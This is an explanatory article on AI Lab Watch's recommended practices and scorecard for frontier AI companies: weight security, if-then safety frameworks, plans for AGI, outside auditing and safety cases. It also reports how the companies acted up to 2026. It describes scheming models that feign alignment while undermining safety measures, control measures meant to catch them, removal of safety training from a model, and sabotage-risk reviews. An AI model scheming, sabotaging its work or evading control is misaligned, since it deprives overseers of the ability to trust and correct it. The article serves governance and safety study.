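# AI Lab Watch's "What AI companies should do": the practices Zach Stein-Perlman expected of frontier AI companies

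## Where the list came from and how it changed between 2024 and 2025

AI Lab Watch is a website about what the companies building the most powerful AI systems should do to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone from April 2024 to September 2025. The site had a blog and a scorecard, on which he rated companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against actions he recommended. He set out those recommendations most fully in prose in an October 2024 post, "What AI companies should do".

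In mid-2025 Stein-Perlman described his field as AI strategy and governance, the study of how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. He published mostly on his own site, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The latter two are discussion sites popular with people who share his worry that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

His recommendations use several specialized terms. Model weights are the very large set of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A company can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own computers and let customers send requests through a programming interface (an API). External deployment means serving customers or the public. Internal deployment is the company's own use of a model, for instance to write the code for the next one. An evaluation, or "eval",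 is a test of a model, and the most important ones here test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. A safety framework (some companies say "responsible scaling policy") is a company's published account of what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities.

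Stein-Perlman called the companies "labs" in his earlier texts. Several readers objected that the word made multibillion-dollar corporations sound like research teams, and the 2025 site uses "companies" almost everywhere, though its name is still AI Lab Watch.

### From a reading list to a scorecard

Stein-Perlman's first attempt at the subject was a reading list of ideas for AI labs, which he posted on 24 April 2023 and kept adding to until July. He left technical safety work aside and sorted other people's papers under headings such as coordination between labs, transparency, publication practices, outside access to models and governance structure. He put security and safety research in a long miscellaneous section near the end. The item he praised most was a survey of expert opinion from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which contained 100 ideas. Strategy researchers could use such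 a list, but a company could not have learned from it which of the 100 ideas to do first.

A year later, Stein-Perlman turned the ideas into grades, publishing the first scorecard on 30 April 2024. Michael Keenan had done most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman told readers that the project was "just me", with no funding, legal entity or affiliation. He asked for help finding an institutional home and said that readers' feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the site or mostly dropped it.

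In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman said that a version of the project designed to win attention would be simpler, with criteria that more people could accept and less emphasis on existential risk. He said it would also have a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring. He did not plan to build it himself and expected somebody else to do so soon.

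Stein-Perlman (2024) published the written list, *What AI companies should do*, on 21 October 2024, six months after the launch. It dropped the grades and described in prose the actions he thought a company should put first. He says at the start that the post is incomplete, and he notes that he mostly does not justify the actions in it. He adds that almost none of the content is original and credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with inspiring much of it.

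The list is meant for responsible companies. Stein-Perlman would first ask other companies for transparency and for steps toward becoming responsible. The list is also limited to unilateral action, meaning steps that a company should take whether or not its competitors do the same. He thought that if companies acted together, each could accept greater sacrifices.

The written list is advice to a company that wants to do the right thing, while the scorecard let outsiders see which companies were doing it. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, Stein-Perlman introduced a separate list of requests to Anthropic by distinguishing his project to "help labs improve" from his crusade to "hold labs accountable". He did not apply this distinction to AI Lab Watch's two parts, but it fits them well.

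Stein-Perlman seems never to have revised the written list. The version of AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* in his newsletter in August 2026 matches the forum version of October 2024 almost word for word. It lacks four short footnote entries, three that name technical methods (adversarial training, filtering of training data and activation engineering) and one instruction to prepare for difficult decisions. The omission could as easily be a formatting accident as an edit. He was still recommending the post in July 2025, when it came first among the recommended articles on the site's front page. Any changes in his approach after October 2024 would therefore have to be found in the scorecard.

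The new scorecard appeared on 26 May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said that it replaced the old one and that he had redone the content from scratch. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, designed the pages to let readers click on a company, category or single cell to see the information behind it. He liked this structure better than the scores, writing "I don't feel great about the numbers", and preferred to think of the scorecard as a collection of information.

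*I made a new safety scorecard*, the AI Lab Watch newsletter's version of his announcement, also introduced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. The site assessed whether the results of companies' published model evaluations supported the companies' conclusions. He hoped to extend it to companies' safeguards and to safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a particular deployment is acceptably safe. By the summer of 2025 the project had three parts: prose advice unchanged since the previous October, a rebuilt scorecard, and a more specialised site for people who work on evaluations.

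### What moved between the versions

AI Lab Watch (2025) divided the overall score into seven weighted categories. Most of them have a clear ancestor in the written list.

| Category in 2025 | Weight | What the company should do | Closest heading in the written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test for dangerous capabilities; prepare to check how models act when the stakes are high | Misuse; Accountability for future deployment decisions |
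| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare to catch scheming models and to use possible schemers safely | Control |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish safety research; help outside researchers | Safety research |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop users from causing catastrophes through the API | Misuse |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect weights and code from the strongest attackers | Security for model weights and code |
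| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities | No single heading; parts of Misuse and Public statements |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and for safety that turns out to be hard | Plan for AGI |

(AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could make top human scientists obsolete.)

Stein-Perlman based each category's weight on both how important it was for safety at the time and how much signal its criteria gave, so a low weight is ambiguous. The 6% for planning could mean that he thought plans were unimportant, or that the available criteria were a poor guide to how well a company had planned. The second reading seems more likely, because the plan for AGI is one of the most developed parts of the written list. He called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and said that he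 endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers.

The 2024 scorecard's categories included risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance, scalable alignment (methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) and the company's alignment program (its research on making AI do what its developers intend). Most of these are named after a stage in a model's life or a part of the company. The 2025 categories are more often named after a danger, such as scheming, misuse or theft, or after something the company can do for people outside it.

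The difference is clearest in the deployment category. In 2024 it covered, among other things, whether a company kept its weights private and whether it checked who its customers were. By 2025 that category was gone, and the dangers it covered were split between two others. Danger from customers came under misuse prevention, and danger from the company's own use of its models came under scheming, whose description specifically mentions internal deployment. Stein-Perlman had already separated the two in the written list, under the headings "Misuse" and "Control".

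The research categories changed too. In 2024 a company could earn points in the training category for having someone work on supervising advanced AI, and further points for its alignment program. Under the 2025 category, called "boosting" safety research, a company should publish its work so that other companies can use it, give outside researchers deep access to its models, and mentor them. The written list likewise treats safety research as a public good that might make another company's AI safer.

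The expected timing also changed. Readers pointed out that some of the 2024 criteria called for countermeasures that made little sense for the weak models of the day, and Stein-Perlman largely accepted this. In the 2025 descriptions, he mostly expects companies to *prepare*. For example, they should be ready to prevent misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". The written list had already taken this approach to security. In it, he asks for what he calls extreme security optionality, the ability to put in place within about three months security that would stop the best state attackers. He does not ask companies to put that security in place yet.

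Scheming gained the most prominence. The 2024 scorecard already had criteria about it scattered through risk assessment and training, enough that one early reader thought the whole site fixated on rogue AI. In the written list it became the subject of the second section, after security, and in 2025 it received its own category, with the second-largest weight. In October 2024 scheming was a risk to "anticipate and prevent", and companies were to have their defences ready by the time models could plausibly scheme coherently. By 2025 AI Lab Watch stated that AIs "show signs" that they would sometimes scheme if they were more capable. It also advises companies that cannot reliably stop their models from scheming to prepare to catch some of the schemers and to use suspect models safely.

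Internal governance, by contrast, became less prominent. In 2024 it was a scored category, with points for a company's legal structure, its whistleblower policies and not binding staff to non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company). In the written list it shrank to a few lines in a footnote of actions that Stein-Perlman called "less important or more speculative". He asks there for a structure and incentives that let the company put safety first in key decisions, a plan for what staff would do during a pause, and a good internal route for raising concerns. He still opposes non-disparagement clauses. He is hesitant about whistleblowing, saying only that companies should not discourage "certain kinds" of it. None of the 2025 categories is called internal governance.

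He did not explain the demotion. It may be partly because governance rules protect the public against companies that would otherwise behave badly, and he was writing for companies that he assumed would behave well. In the main text he makes the same argument about helping staff to blow the whistle externally, saying that some forms have drawbacks and that the benefit is smaller at a more responsible company. That would not explain the 2025 scorecard, on which he rated seven companies of very different quality. There, the more likely reason is that governance is hard to judge from outside, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a board would stop a dangerous project. Stein-Perlman warned on the site that the criteria were not exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure. He was still interested in corporate conduct, and the front page of the 2025 site linked to separate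 articles on the companies' commitments and on what he called their integrity incidents.

Two other headings in the written list have no category of their own in the 2025 scorecard: "Let staff share views", on employees' freedom to discuss AI risk, and "Policy engagement", on informing policymakers and not obstructing good policy. Stein-Perlman kept tracking policy engagement outside the scores, on a page about the companies' lobbying. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which was based on that page, he concluded that every American frontier AI company opposed strong regulation to some degree.

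### The end of maintenance

Soon after the scorecard was rebuilt, Stein-Perlman posted a notice on the site saying that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025. He wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else, but didn't give a reason for stopping or name a successor.

His other writing from the period gives no reason. The September post on lobbying was the newsletter's last, though it contains no hint of a farewell. As of June 2026, the newsletter's directory entry, Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, showed 20 issues and none after that post. In October 2025 he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether political donations can harm a career, and in December about the tax treatment of donations. By 2026 Stein-Perlman described his work as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy (research on where donors concerned with the far future should give) and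 listed AI Lab Watch under "previously". The obvious guess is that he stopped because his work changed, though he has not said so.

By then, the Future of Life Institute was already running its *AI Safety Index* (2024), the closest thing to the version he had expected somebody else to build. Seven AI and governance experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded six companies in six domains. The index has an organisation and a panel behind it, which AI Lab Watch lacked. It is a separate project, however, and uses its own criteria rather than Stein-Perlman's list and weights.

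## The practices and the reasons given for them

Stein-Perlman's standard for the items in the written list is that a responsible company should take a step on its own if the gain in safety is worth the loss in competitiveness. He grants that some of the steps are burdensome. He seems to care about competitiveness partly for the sake of safety, since a responsible company that falls far behind leaves the lead to less scrupulous ones.

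In *I wrote this for someone but maybe it’s helpful for others*, a short note that refers readers to the list, Stein-Perlman says he roughly wants irresponsible companies to become responsible by writing a great safety framework. For a relatively responsible company, his top priorities are security and "control", meaning safeguards against models that may be scheming.

The list contains little argument. Stein-Perlman says on AI Lab Watch that a good version would give the motivation for each action, answer the obvious objections and say which drawbacks are worth accepting. Some items name a goal but not how the company should reach it.

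He also makes two exceptions to his claim that the actions are cost-effective. He is unsure about preventing misuse because misuse "has positive second-order effects". He doesn't say what these effects are, but he presumably means that a limited incident could persuade governments and companies to take larger dangers seriously. He is unsure about accountability for risk assessment because it may achieve little if only one company does it.

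### Security

Stein-Perlman argues most fully for security, mostly in footnotes. He starts from a future point at which AI can "massively" accelerate AI research, though he doesn't quantify the term here. From then on, whoever steals a model's weights can use the model to build more powerful ones quickly. He thinks such theft would enable misuse and conflict between states, and would rule out any agreement that depends on few people having the technology. It would also prevent American companies from slowing down unilaterally while keeping a lead. This last consequence matters a great deal for his AGI plan, which requires somebody to slow down.

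RAND (2024), in its report on protecting model weights, explains why a stolen copy is so useful. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Apart from computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal. A thief could also remove the model's safety training. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his research group had done this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and added that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it.

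Stein-Perlman did not ask for full security at once because, he argued, extreme security is burdensome to operate under and was not yet necessary in October 2024. RAND's scale of security levels runs from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5 (SL5), which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's best state hackers. At SL5 a company has to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use, supervise everyone who gets near them, and maintain eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, left open whether a company at SL5 could run its models for users at all.

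Stein-Perlman expects AI to help substantially with security by the time extreme security is necessary. Companies should still start early, beginning with physical work that has to happen in sequence, because it is slow and will be hard for AI to accelerate. His example is building or retrofitting data centers so that they can be made extremely secure later.

Later work by security specialists supports this step. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, devoted their first draft to requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as those for facilities and hardware. They warn that chip makers need years to develop security features, so AI companies have to approach them while the chips are still being designed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) likewise proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities.

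So Stein-Perlman asks only for the option of extreme security. Besides the three-month limit, he would accept, for example, spending $10 billion to put the security in place, plus $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research. At that rate a year's research would take four years. If AI had tripled the pace of research and the two effects multiplied, the company would be working at three quarters of its original speed. These burdens are enormous, but an option that would basically require the company to stop research doesn't count, presumably because no company would use it.

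Stein-Perlman thought that AI able to massively accelerate research could plausibly appear as early as 2027, so companies should plan to have the option before then. This was ambitious, since Ladish reported an early RAND suggestion that some of the necessary research and development could take as long as five years, which from early 2024 would mean 2029. The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029 and allows six months for activation, compared with Stein-Perlman's three. Its target is easier to meet but would come too late to protect a model that arrived in 2027.

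Stein-Perlman calls SL5 a reasonable aim for now, but probably insufficient once AI massively accelerates research. Thiergart and colleagues design for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion to spend over several years. Stein-Perlman expects the weights to become some of the most valuable assets in history, which could justify a much larger attack, and he expects AI to help the attackers. It is unclear whether any defence would then hold. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top state operations, while others thought the much cheaper measures of Level 3 would stop everyone.

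Stein-Perlman wants companies to protect weights and code, but not necessarily secrets such as research ideas. He considers weights more important and easier to protect. Keeping every idea secret would also stop employees from talking to outsiders, which he fears would make them think less clearly. RAND, in a later report on algorithmic insights, agrees that insights are far harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The two categories overlap, since a thief who gets the code also gets some of the ideas.

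In the meantime, a company should draw up a roadmap and explain its security goals in public. It could also publish evidence, such as a redacted summary by the testers it hires to break in. A footnote adds some concrete measures: limiting how much data can leave the system, requiring several people to approve sensitive access, and asking the US government to help vet staff and test defences.

### If-then planning, and why a promise to pause is not enough

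Stein-Perlman generally favours if-then planning, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a particular dangerous capability or warning sign appears. He thinks it should satisfy both people who expect warning signs and people who don't. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that people who think dangerous capabilities are far away have little reason to object, because if they are right, the plan never calls for any intervention. Painter, the policy director of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, had also seen such plans lead companies to hire more people for security and safety. Once managers see that missing safeguards could delay the next model, they stop treating the work as public relations.

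A safety framework is a plan of this kind. Stein-Perlman wants it to include regular evaluations, capability thresholds set in advance, and specific responses when a model crosses one. He also wants the company to prepare for a pause so that pausing would be less disruptive, and perhaps to give employees a way to flag false statements. He concedes that nobody can yet do all of this very well.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to start "sprinting" immediately for the option of extreme security, whether or not they had promised not to create a very dangerous model until its weights would be secure. He agreed that this promise, the obvious if-then commitment for security, would be enough if the company could carry it out well. But he thought companies were not on track to have extreme security in time. A company that reached the threshold unprepared would either go ahead unsafely or pause while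 less scrupulous competitors continued.

This seems right to me on timing, because a plan that starts building only when the warning sign appears is too late if the building takes years. Painter's account of the incentives also supports it. He thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because somebody else was crossing them. He said a company in that position should publicly admit that it is no longer managing the risk adequately and ask the state to intervene. That might lead to a collective solution, but it would not make the weights any more secure in the meantime.

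### Scheming, misuse and outside auditors

A company should have its defences against scheming ready in time and test whether its models have the abilities that scheming would require. If it catches a model scheming, it should take the incident seriously, tell others, restrict or pause the model's use, and learn from the example.

To guard against misuse by customers, a company should decide before release which kinds of harm it is worried about, test the model for the relevant abilities, and try hard to draw those abilities out, since a half-hearted test can make a capable model look harmless. It should publish the tests and results and give outside evaluators good access. Once a model might be dangerous, the company should keep the weights private and offer the model through an API or something similar, so that it can monitor requests, block suspicious ones and identify suspicious users.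 Stein-Perlman lists training models to refuse harmful requests only as a "maybe". If a release would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, the company should deploy the model more narrowly or cautiously.

Under the practice he calls accountability for future deployment decisions, a company should be presenting its risk assessments and deployment plans to external auditors by the time AI can triple the rate of research and development. It might write a safety case for each planned deployment, and it should give the auditors more information when they ask. The auditors would then publish a summary that includes how well the company is doing, the main problems, their own uncertainties and an estimate of the overall risk. He regards this as a partial substitute for a safety framework, though he thinks companies should still make at least high-level if-then commitments.

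He doesn't explain why he chose tripling. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for a developer called Magma, uses much the same threshold. Its priorities change once AI makes AI software research more than about three times faster. This speedup is hard to measure. Painter suggested that tests of individual tasks might no longer show how far AI can automate AI research, and that companies might have to look at how much they use AI internally.

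Auditors would face a related difficulty. According to Painter in early 2025, companies were arguing that their models were safe because the models could not do dangerous things, but tests hard enough to support that argument were becoming difficult to make. Once a company can no longer make that argument, it has to show that its safeguards work on a model that is capable of harm. Independent auditors seem more valuable then, because the judgement is harder and the company has more reason to be lenient with itself. But the auditors in Stein-Perlman's proposal can only report and cannot stop a deployment, which may be part of why he doubts that one company's accountability would change much.

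### The plan for AGI

Stein-Perlman thinks a company should know what it will do when it builds AGI, beyond making the AGI safe. One example he gives of a bad plan is to solve AI safety perfectly and then hand things over to some democratic process. He objects to this plan because he expects solving safety to take years after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) comes within reach. During those years, somebody would by default build it without strong reason to believe it was safe, or do something else unacceptable.

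In the best plan Stein-Perlman has heard, a company first aims for a less powerful system, an AI that can replace top human scientists and that people can trust enough to defer to, even on what to do about AI as a whole. This AI would need good judgement and could ask people questions as it went along, but it would not need to work out humanity's ideal values and put them into effect. He tells companies to assume that building such systems and giving them enough time will take 5 to 10 years after AGI.

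No company can count on having that long while others are racing it, so the plan depends on the US government. The company would inform the government and persuade it to ensure that nobody builds wildly superintelligent AI for a while. Access to AGI weights would probably be limited to allied projects with excellent security and control. The company would use its AGI to make the policy more attractive, by making the government willing to give up more for it and by creating rewards for countries that go along and penalties for those that don't. The company would also need excellent security and control, since a stolen or uncontrolled AGI could speed up development even if everyone else were willing to wait.

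Stein-Perlman says he took this plan, and the wish for such a plan, largely from Greenblatt, who does not necessarily endorse his version. He also compares it with a strategy from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and offers other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. Stein-Perlman objects that Amodei does not address the likely possibility that the democracies should themselves delay superintelligence.

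In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) later sorted plans by how much political will they require. He allows about 10 years with strong international cooperation, 1 to 3 years if the US government secures the time, and 2 to 9 months if a leading company has only its own lead to use. By this reckoning, the 5 to 10 years in Stein-Perlman's plan need US government support and also the acceptance of most other countries with advanced AI, which may be why he gives so much attention to rewards and penalties.

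Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a fuller account of deferring to AIs. The AIs must not be scheming and must do good work on messy, open-ended problems where people cannot check the results. The hope is that the first AIs needn't be perfect, only good enough to make their successors more trustworthy and wiser, with each generation doing the same for the next. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% with a small or moderate lead, for example a month, provided that the first AIs are good enough. That is a big condition, and Redwood Research says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks. If its estimate is about right, most of Stein-Perlman's 5 to 10 years would go into making the first AIs trustworthy.

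Stein-Perlman would like the company's plan to be a playbook covering what to do if its assumptions fail, what other companies and countries will be doing, and what situation the company hopes to end up in. He thinks the company should publish the basic plan unless doing so would have significant downsides or undermine the plan.

### Research, openness and internal governance

The remaining practices are less burdensome for companies, and Stein-Perlman gives them only a few lines each. He wants outside safety researchers to have deeper access to released models, for instance to retrain them, use them with the filters off or inspect their internal workings. He also wants companies to publish their own safety research, but some of it also makes models more capable, and some safeguards work better if their details stay secret. For those safeguards, sharing the details only with other companies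 may provide most of the benefit. He thinks research that only improves capabilities should generally stay unpublished. The 2025 scorecard on AI Lab Watch kept a version of this exception, under which companies should share information about risks but withhold some capabilities research.

Several items concern what a company tells people. It should tell policymakers what AI can do, and tell them about misalignment and scheming once there is better evidence. Its leaders should talk about extreme risks, including the worst outcome they consider plausible and how likely they think it is. Stein-Perlman suggests they might also give the probability under certain assumptions, such as governments taking no major action or the leading companies being unwilling to accept a large extra cost to make AI safe. This would show how much a company thinks safety depends on other people's choices. In a separate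 post on commitments, AI Lab Watch recommends that a company announce its good actions and, where relevant, show that it is taking them, partly because this draws attention to them.

Stein-Perlman wants employees to be free to discuss AI risk, including in public, as long as they protect confidential information. The company should ideally encourage this, and at least avoid discouraging it.

The internal-governance items in the footnote would help that freedom have some effect, for instance by giving employees a good internal route for raising concerns. Stein-Perlman objects to non-disparagement terms in severance agreements as well as in other contracts. An employee who has signed such terms may be unable to criticise the company's safety record even after leaving.

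## How the companies scored and what they have done since

When Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard, on 15 September 2025, Anthropic came first with 28%. Google DeepMind had 20% and OpenAI 18%, and none of the other four companies had more than 5%. The results on 13 July were nearly the same. The table gives all scores as percentages, with Anthropic's category scores from September and the other companies' from July.

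| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 70 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
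| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall, 13 July** | | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Overall, 15 September** | | 28 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Anthropic's overall score is the weighted average of its seven category scores:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 4 + 0.14 × 70 + 0.12 × 14 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 28.2

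Nearly 22 of Anthropic's 28 points come from risk assessment and safety research. The scheming, misuse and extreme security categories together account for 45% of the total weight, and Anthropic earned fewer than 3 of those 45 points. No company scored above 8% on scheming or 5% on extreme security. The companies did not have very different strengths, and a hypothetical company with the best July score in every category would have reached only about 29%.

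The companies did best at work that safety staff can largely do by themselves, such as testing models and publishing papers, and worst at preparations that would require the whole company to spend money or slow down. Similarly, Stein-Perlman thought in 2025 that Google DeepMind's safety team had good plans, and that the bigger obstacle was getting the leadership to accept moderately burdensome measures. He thought the same about Anthropic.

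The scores changed little between July and September. Anthropic gained one point on scheming and two each on research and misuse. xAI gained one point, which may reflect its first model card (a public report on a model's testing). xAI published the card that summer, along with a safety framework. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful" in the headline of his newsletter issue about it, as listed by Reletter.

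### The investigations behind the low marks

Around the launch of the first scorecard in 2024, Stein-Perlman sent the companies a long list of questions, which he published as *Questions for labs*. He asked Meta whether any level of risk would lead it to stop releasing model weights. He asked Anthropic whether its shareholders could abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its board members. His questions to several companies included how hard it would be for China to steal their weights and whether they would promise to disclose every security breach. A week later he had received one reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. He had been unable to reach Microsoft.

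Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent Stein-Perlman corrections. For example, Anthropic's safety policy seemed to require tests only during training, but Hatfield-Dodds explained that this was a drafting error and that tests continued every three months after release. Stein-Perlman updated the site and raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. The change suggests that some of the low marks reflected a lack of public information as well as inaction.

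Anthropic scored 48% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Between the two scores, Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard and gave much more weight to scheming, on which every company did badly. The scores therefore measure different things, and the drop does not mean that Anthropic became less safe.

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman looked more closely at outside testing of models. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, he reported that METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in AI safety had believed that METR routinely tested new models before release. Google DeepMind had let outside groups test two Gemini models, but only with the safety training in place, and it did not let them retrain the models. He thought this testing was too shallow, because a tester who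 fails to get dangerous help from a restricted model has learned little about what a determined user could get.

The companies invite outside experts to try to make their models misbehave ("red-teaming"), but Stein-Perlman did not accept this as a substitute for testing by specialist evaluators. He estimated that a red-teamer typically spends about 10 hours with a model, whereas a specialist evaluator brings tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant engineering support, which puzzled Stein-Perlman because he could not see why giving evaluators early API access should be difficult. A commenter relayed another explanation from someone at one of the companies, who said that outside evaluators were slow and worse than the company's own staff at bringing out a model's abilities.

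By February 2025 more companies had safety frameworks, because many had promised to publish one before that month's AI summit in Paris. Stein-Perlman judged the frameworks "mostly toothless". He said a company that wanted a framework that changed nothing would set vague or very high danger thresholds, leave its tests unspecified, promise to make the model safe somehow, and include no accountability. He thought the new frameworks were basically like that and some of the older ones were slightly better.

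| Company | His main criticisms in February 2025 | What he gave credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Does not name its tests; responds to danger with "further review and mitigations" | Takes security seriously, though without specifics |
| Meta | High, vague thresholds; vague tests and responses; no accountability | Suggests it would not release the weights of a dangerous model |
| xAI | A draft for future models; cheap misuse tests; no safeguards against misalignment | Plans to tie thresholds to test results |
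| Amazon | High, vague thresholds; vague tests and safeguards | Lists its current security practices |
| OpenAI | Vague throughout; no accountability; a bad record of following its framework | Almost decent tests in the past |
| Google DeepMind | Hardly a commitment; low security levels; no accountability | Covers deceptive models and how to monitor them |
| Anthropic | Stops at the third of its safety levels; nothing on control; little accountability | Otherwise "fine" |

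Stein-Perlman was too hard on xAI at first. After another reader objected, he apologised for his sloppiness and agreed that xAI's example thresholds seemed reasonably low. He still doubted that xAI would test its safeguards properly. Checking that a model refuses a standard set of harmful questions does not show whether a skilled attacker could get round the refusals. He wanted a capable team to try, and either to fail or to find it so laborious that the AI made causing harm no easier.

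Risk assessment was one of the companies' better categories, but Stein-Perlman had a low opinion of their work on it. His main complaint in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, from June 2025, was that companies published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's biology tests of its model o3 are an example of the problem. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them above its threshold for high risk. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, or becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, OpenAI's model matched or clearly beat human experts. These results look like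 evidence of dangerous ability, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the threshold. It could have argued that a model can do well on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, but it did not, and it did not say what result would have changed its mind.

He also thought companies tested their models under conditions that understated the models' abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta had no good grounds for saying so. Stein-Perlman admits he picked striking examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic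 comparison.

In the comments on the post, Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered. He did not expect test results to have much effect on what companies did, and said that perhaps dangerous-capability evaluations "don't really matter".

### Outside auditors and safety cases in 2026

The use of outside auditors has changed the most since he wrote. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI said that independent assessments help to validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

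Anthropic also let outsiders check its written arguments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR also reviewed Anthropic's revised version. In May, METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. This is close to what Stein-Perlman had in mind, which was for a company to state why it thinks a model is safe and for an outsider with access to confidential material to publish an opinion.

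When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had much deeper access than Google DeepMind had given its testers in 2024. It received a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it was published.

Both companies went further in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential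 information and ask for delays. Outside testers have already found gaps in how companies monitor their own AI agents.

These arrangements give outsiders more insight than they had when Stein-Perlman wrote the list. The arrangements still depend on the companies' goodwill, and a right to inspect falls short of the published risk estimates he asked for. He doubted that accountability at a single company would achieve much, but that concern applies less now that two leading rivals have embedded assessors.

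Safety cases have spread more slowly. In an August 2025 newsletter issue (the opening is on Reletter), Stein-Perlman wrote that companies had started basing their safety claims on safeguards, instead of on their models' lack of dangerous capabilities, only about three months earlier.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters for scheming because Stein-Perlman was most worried about scheming models being used inside the company. In early 2025 he had found OpenAI's handling of internal deployment even worse than its testing before release. A company could still repeat the fault he found in the o3 report by presenting good results in a safety case without explaining why they imply safety.

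### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

More companies now have safety frameworks, but the promises in them have weakened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its critics were still citing the decision in November, The Next Web reported. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project, which tracks changes to company policies, concluded in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies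 seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model.

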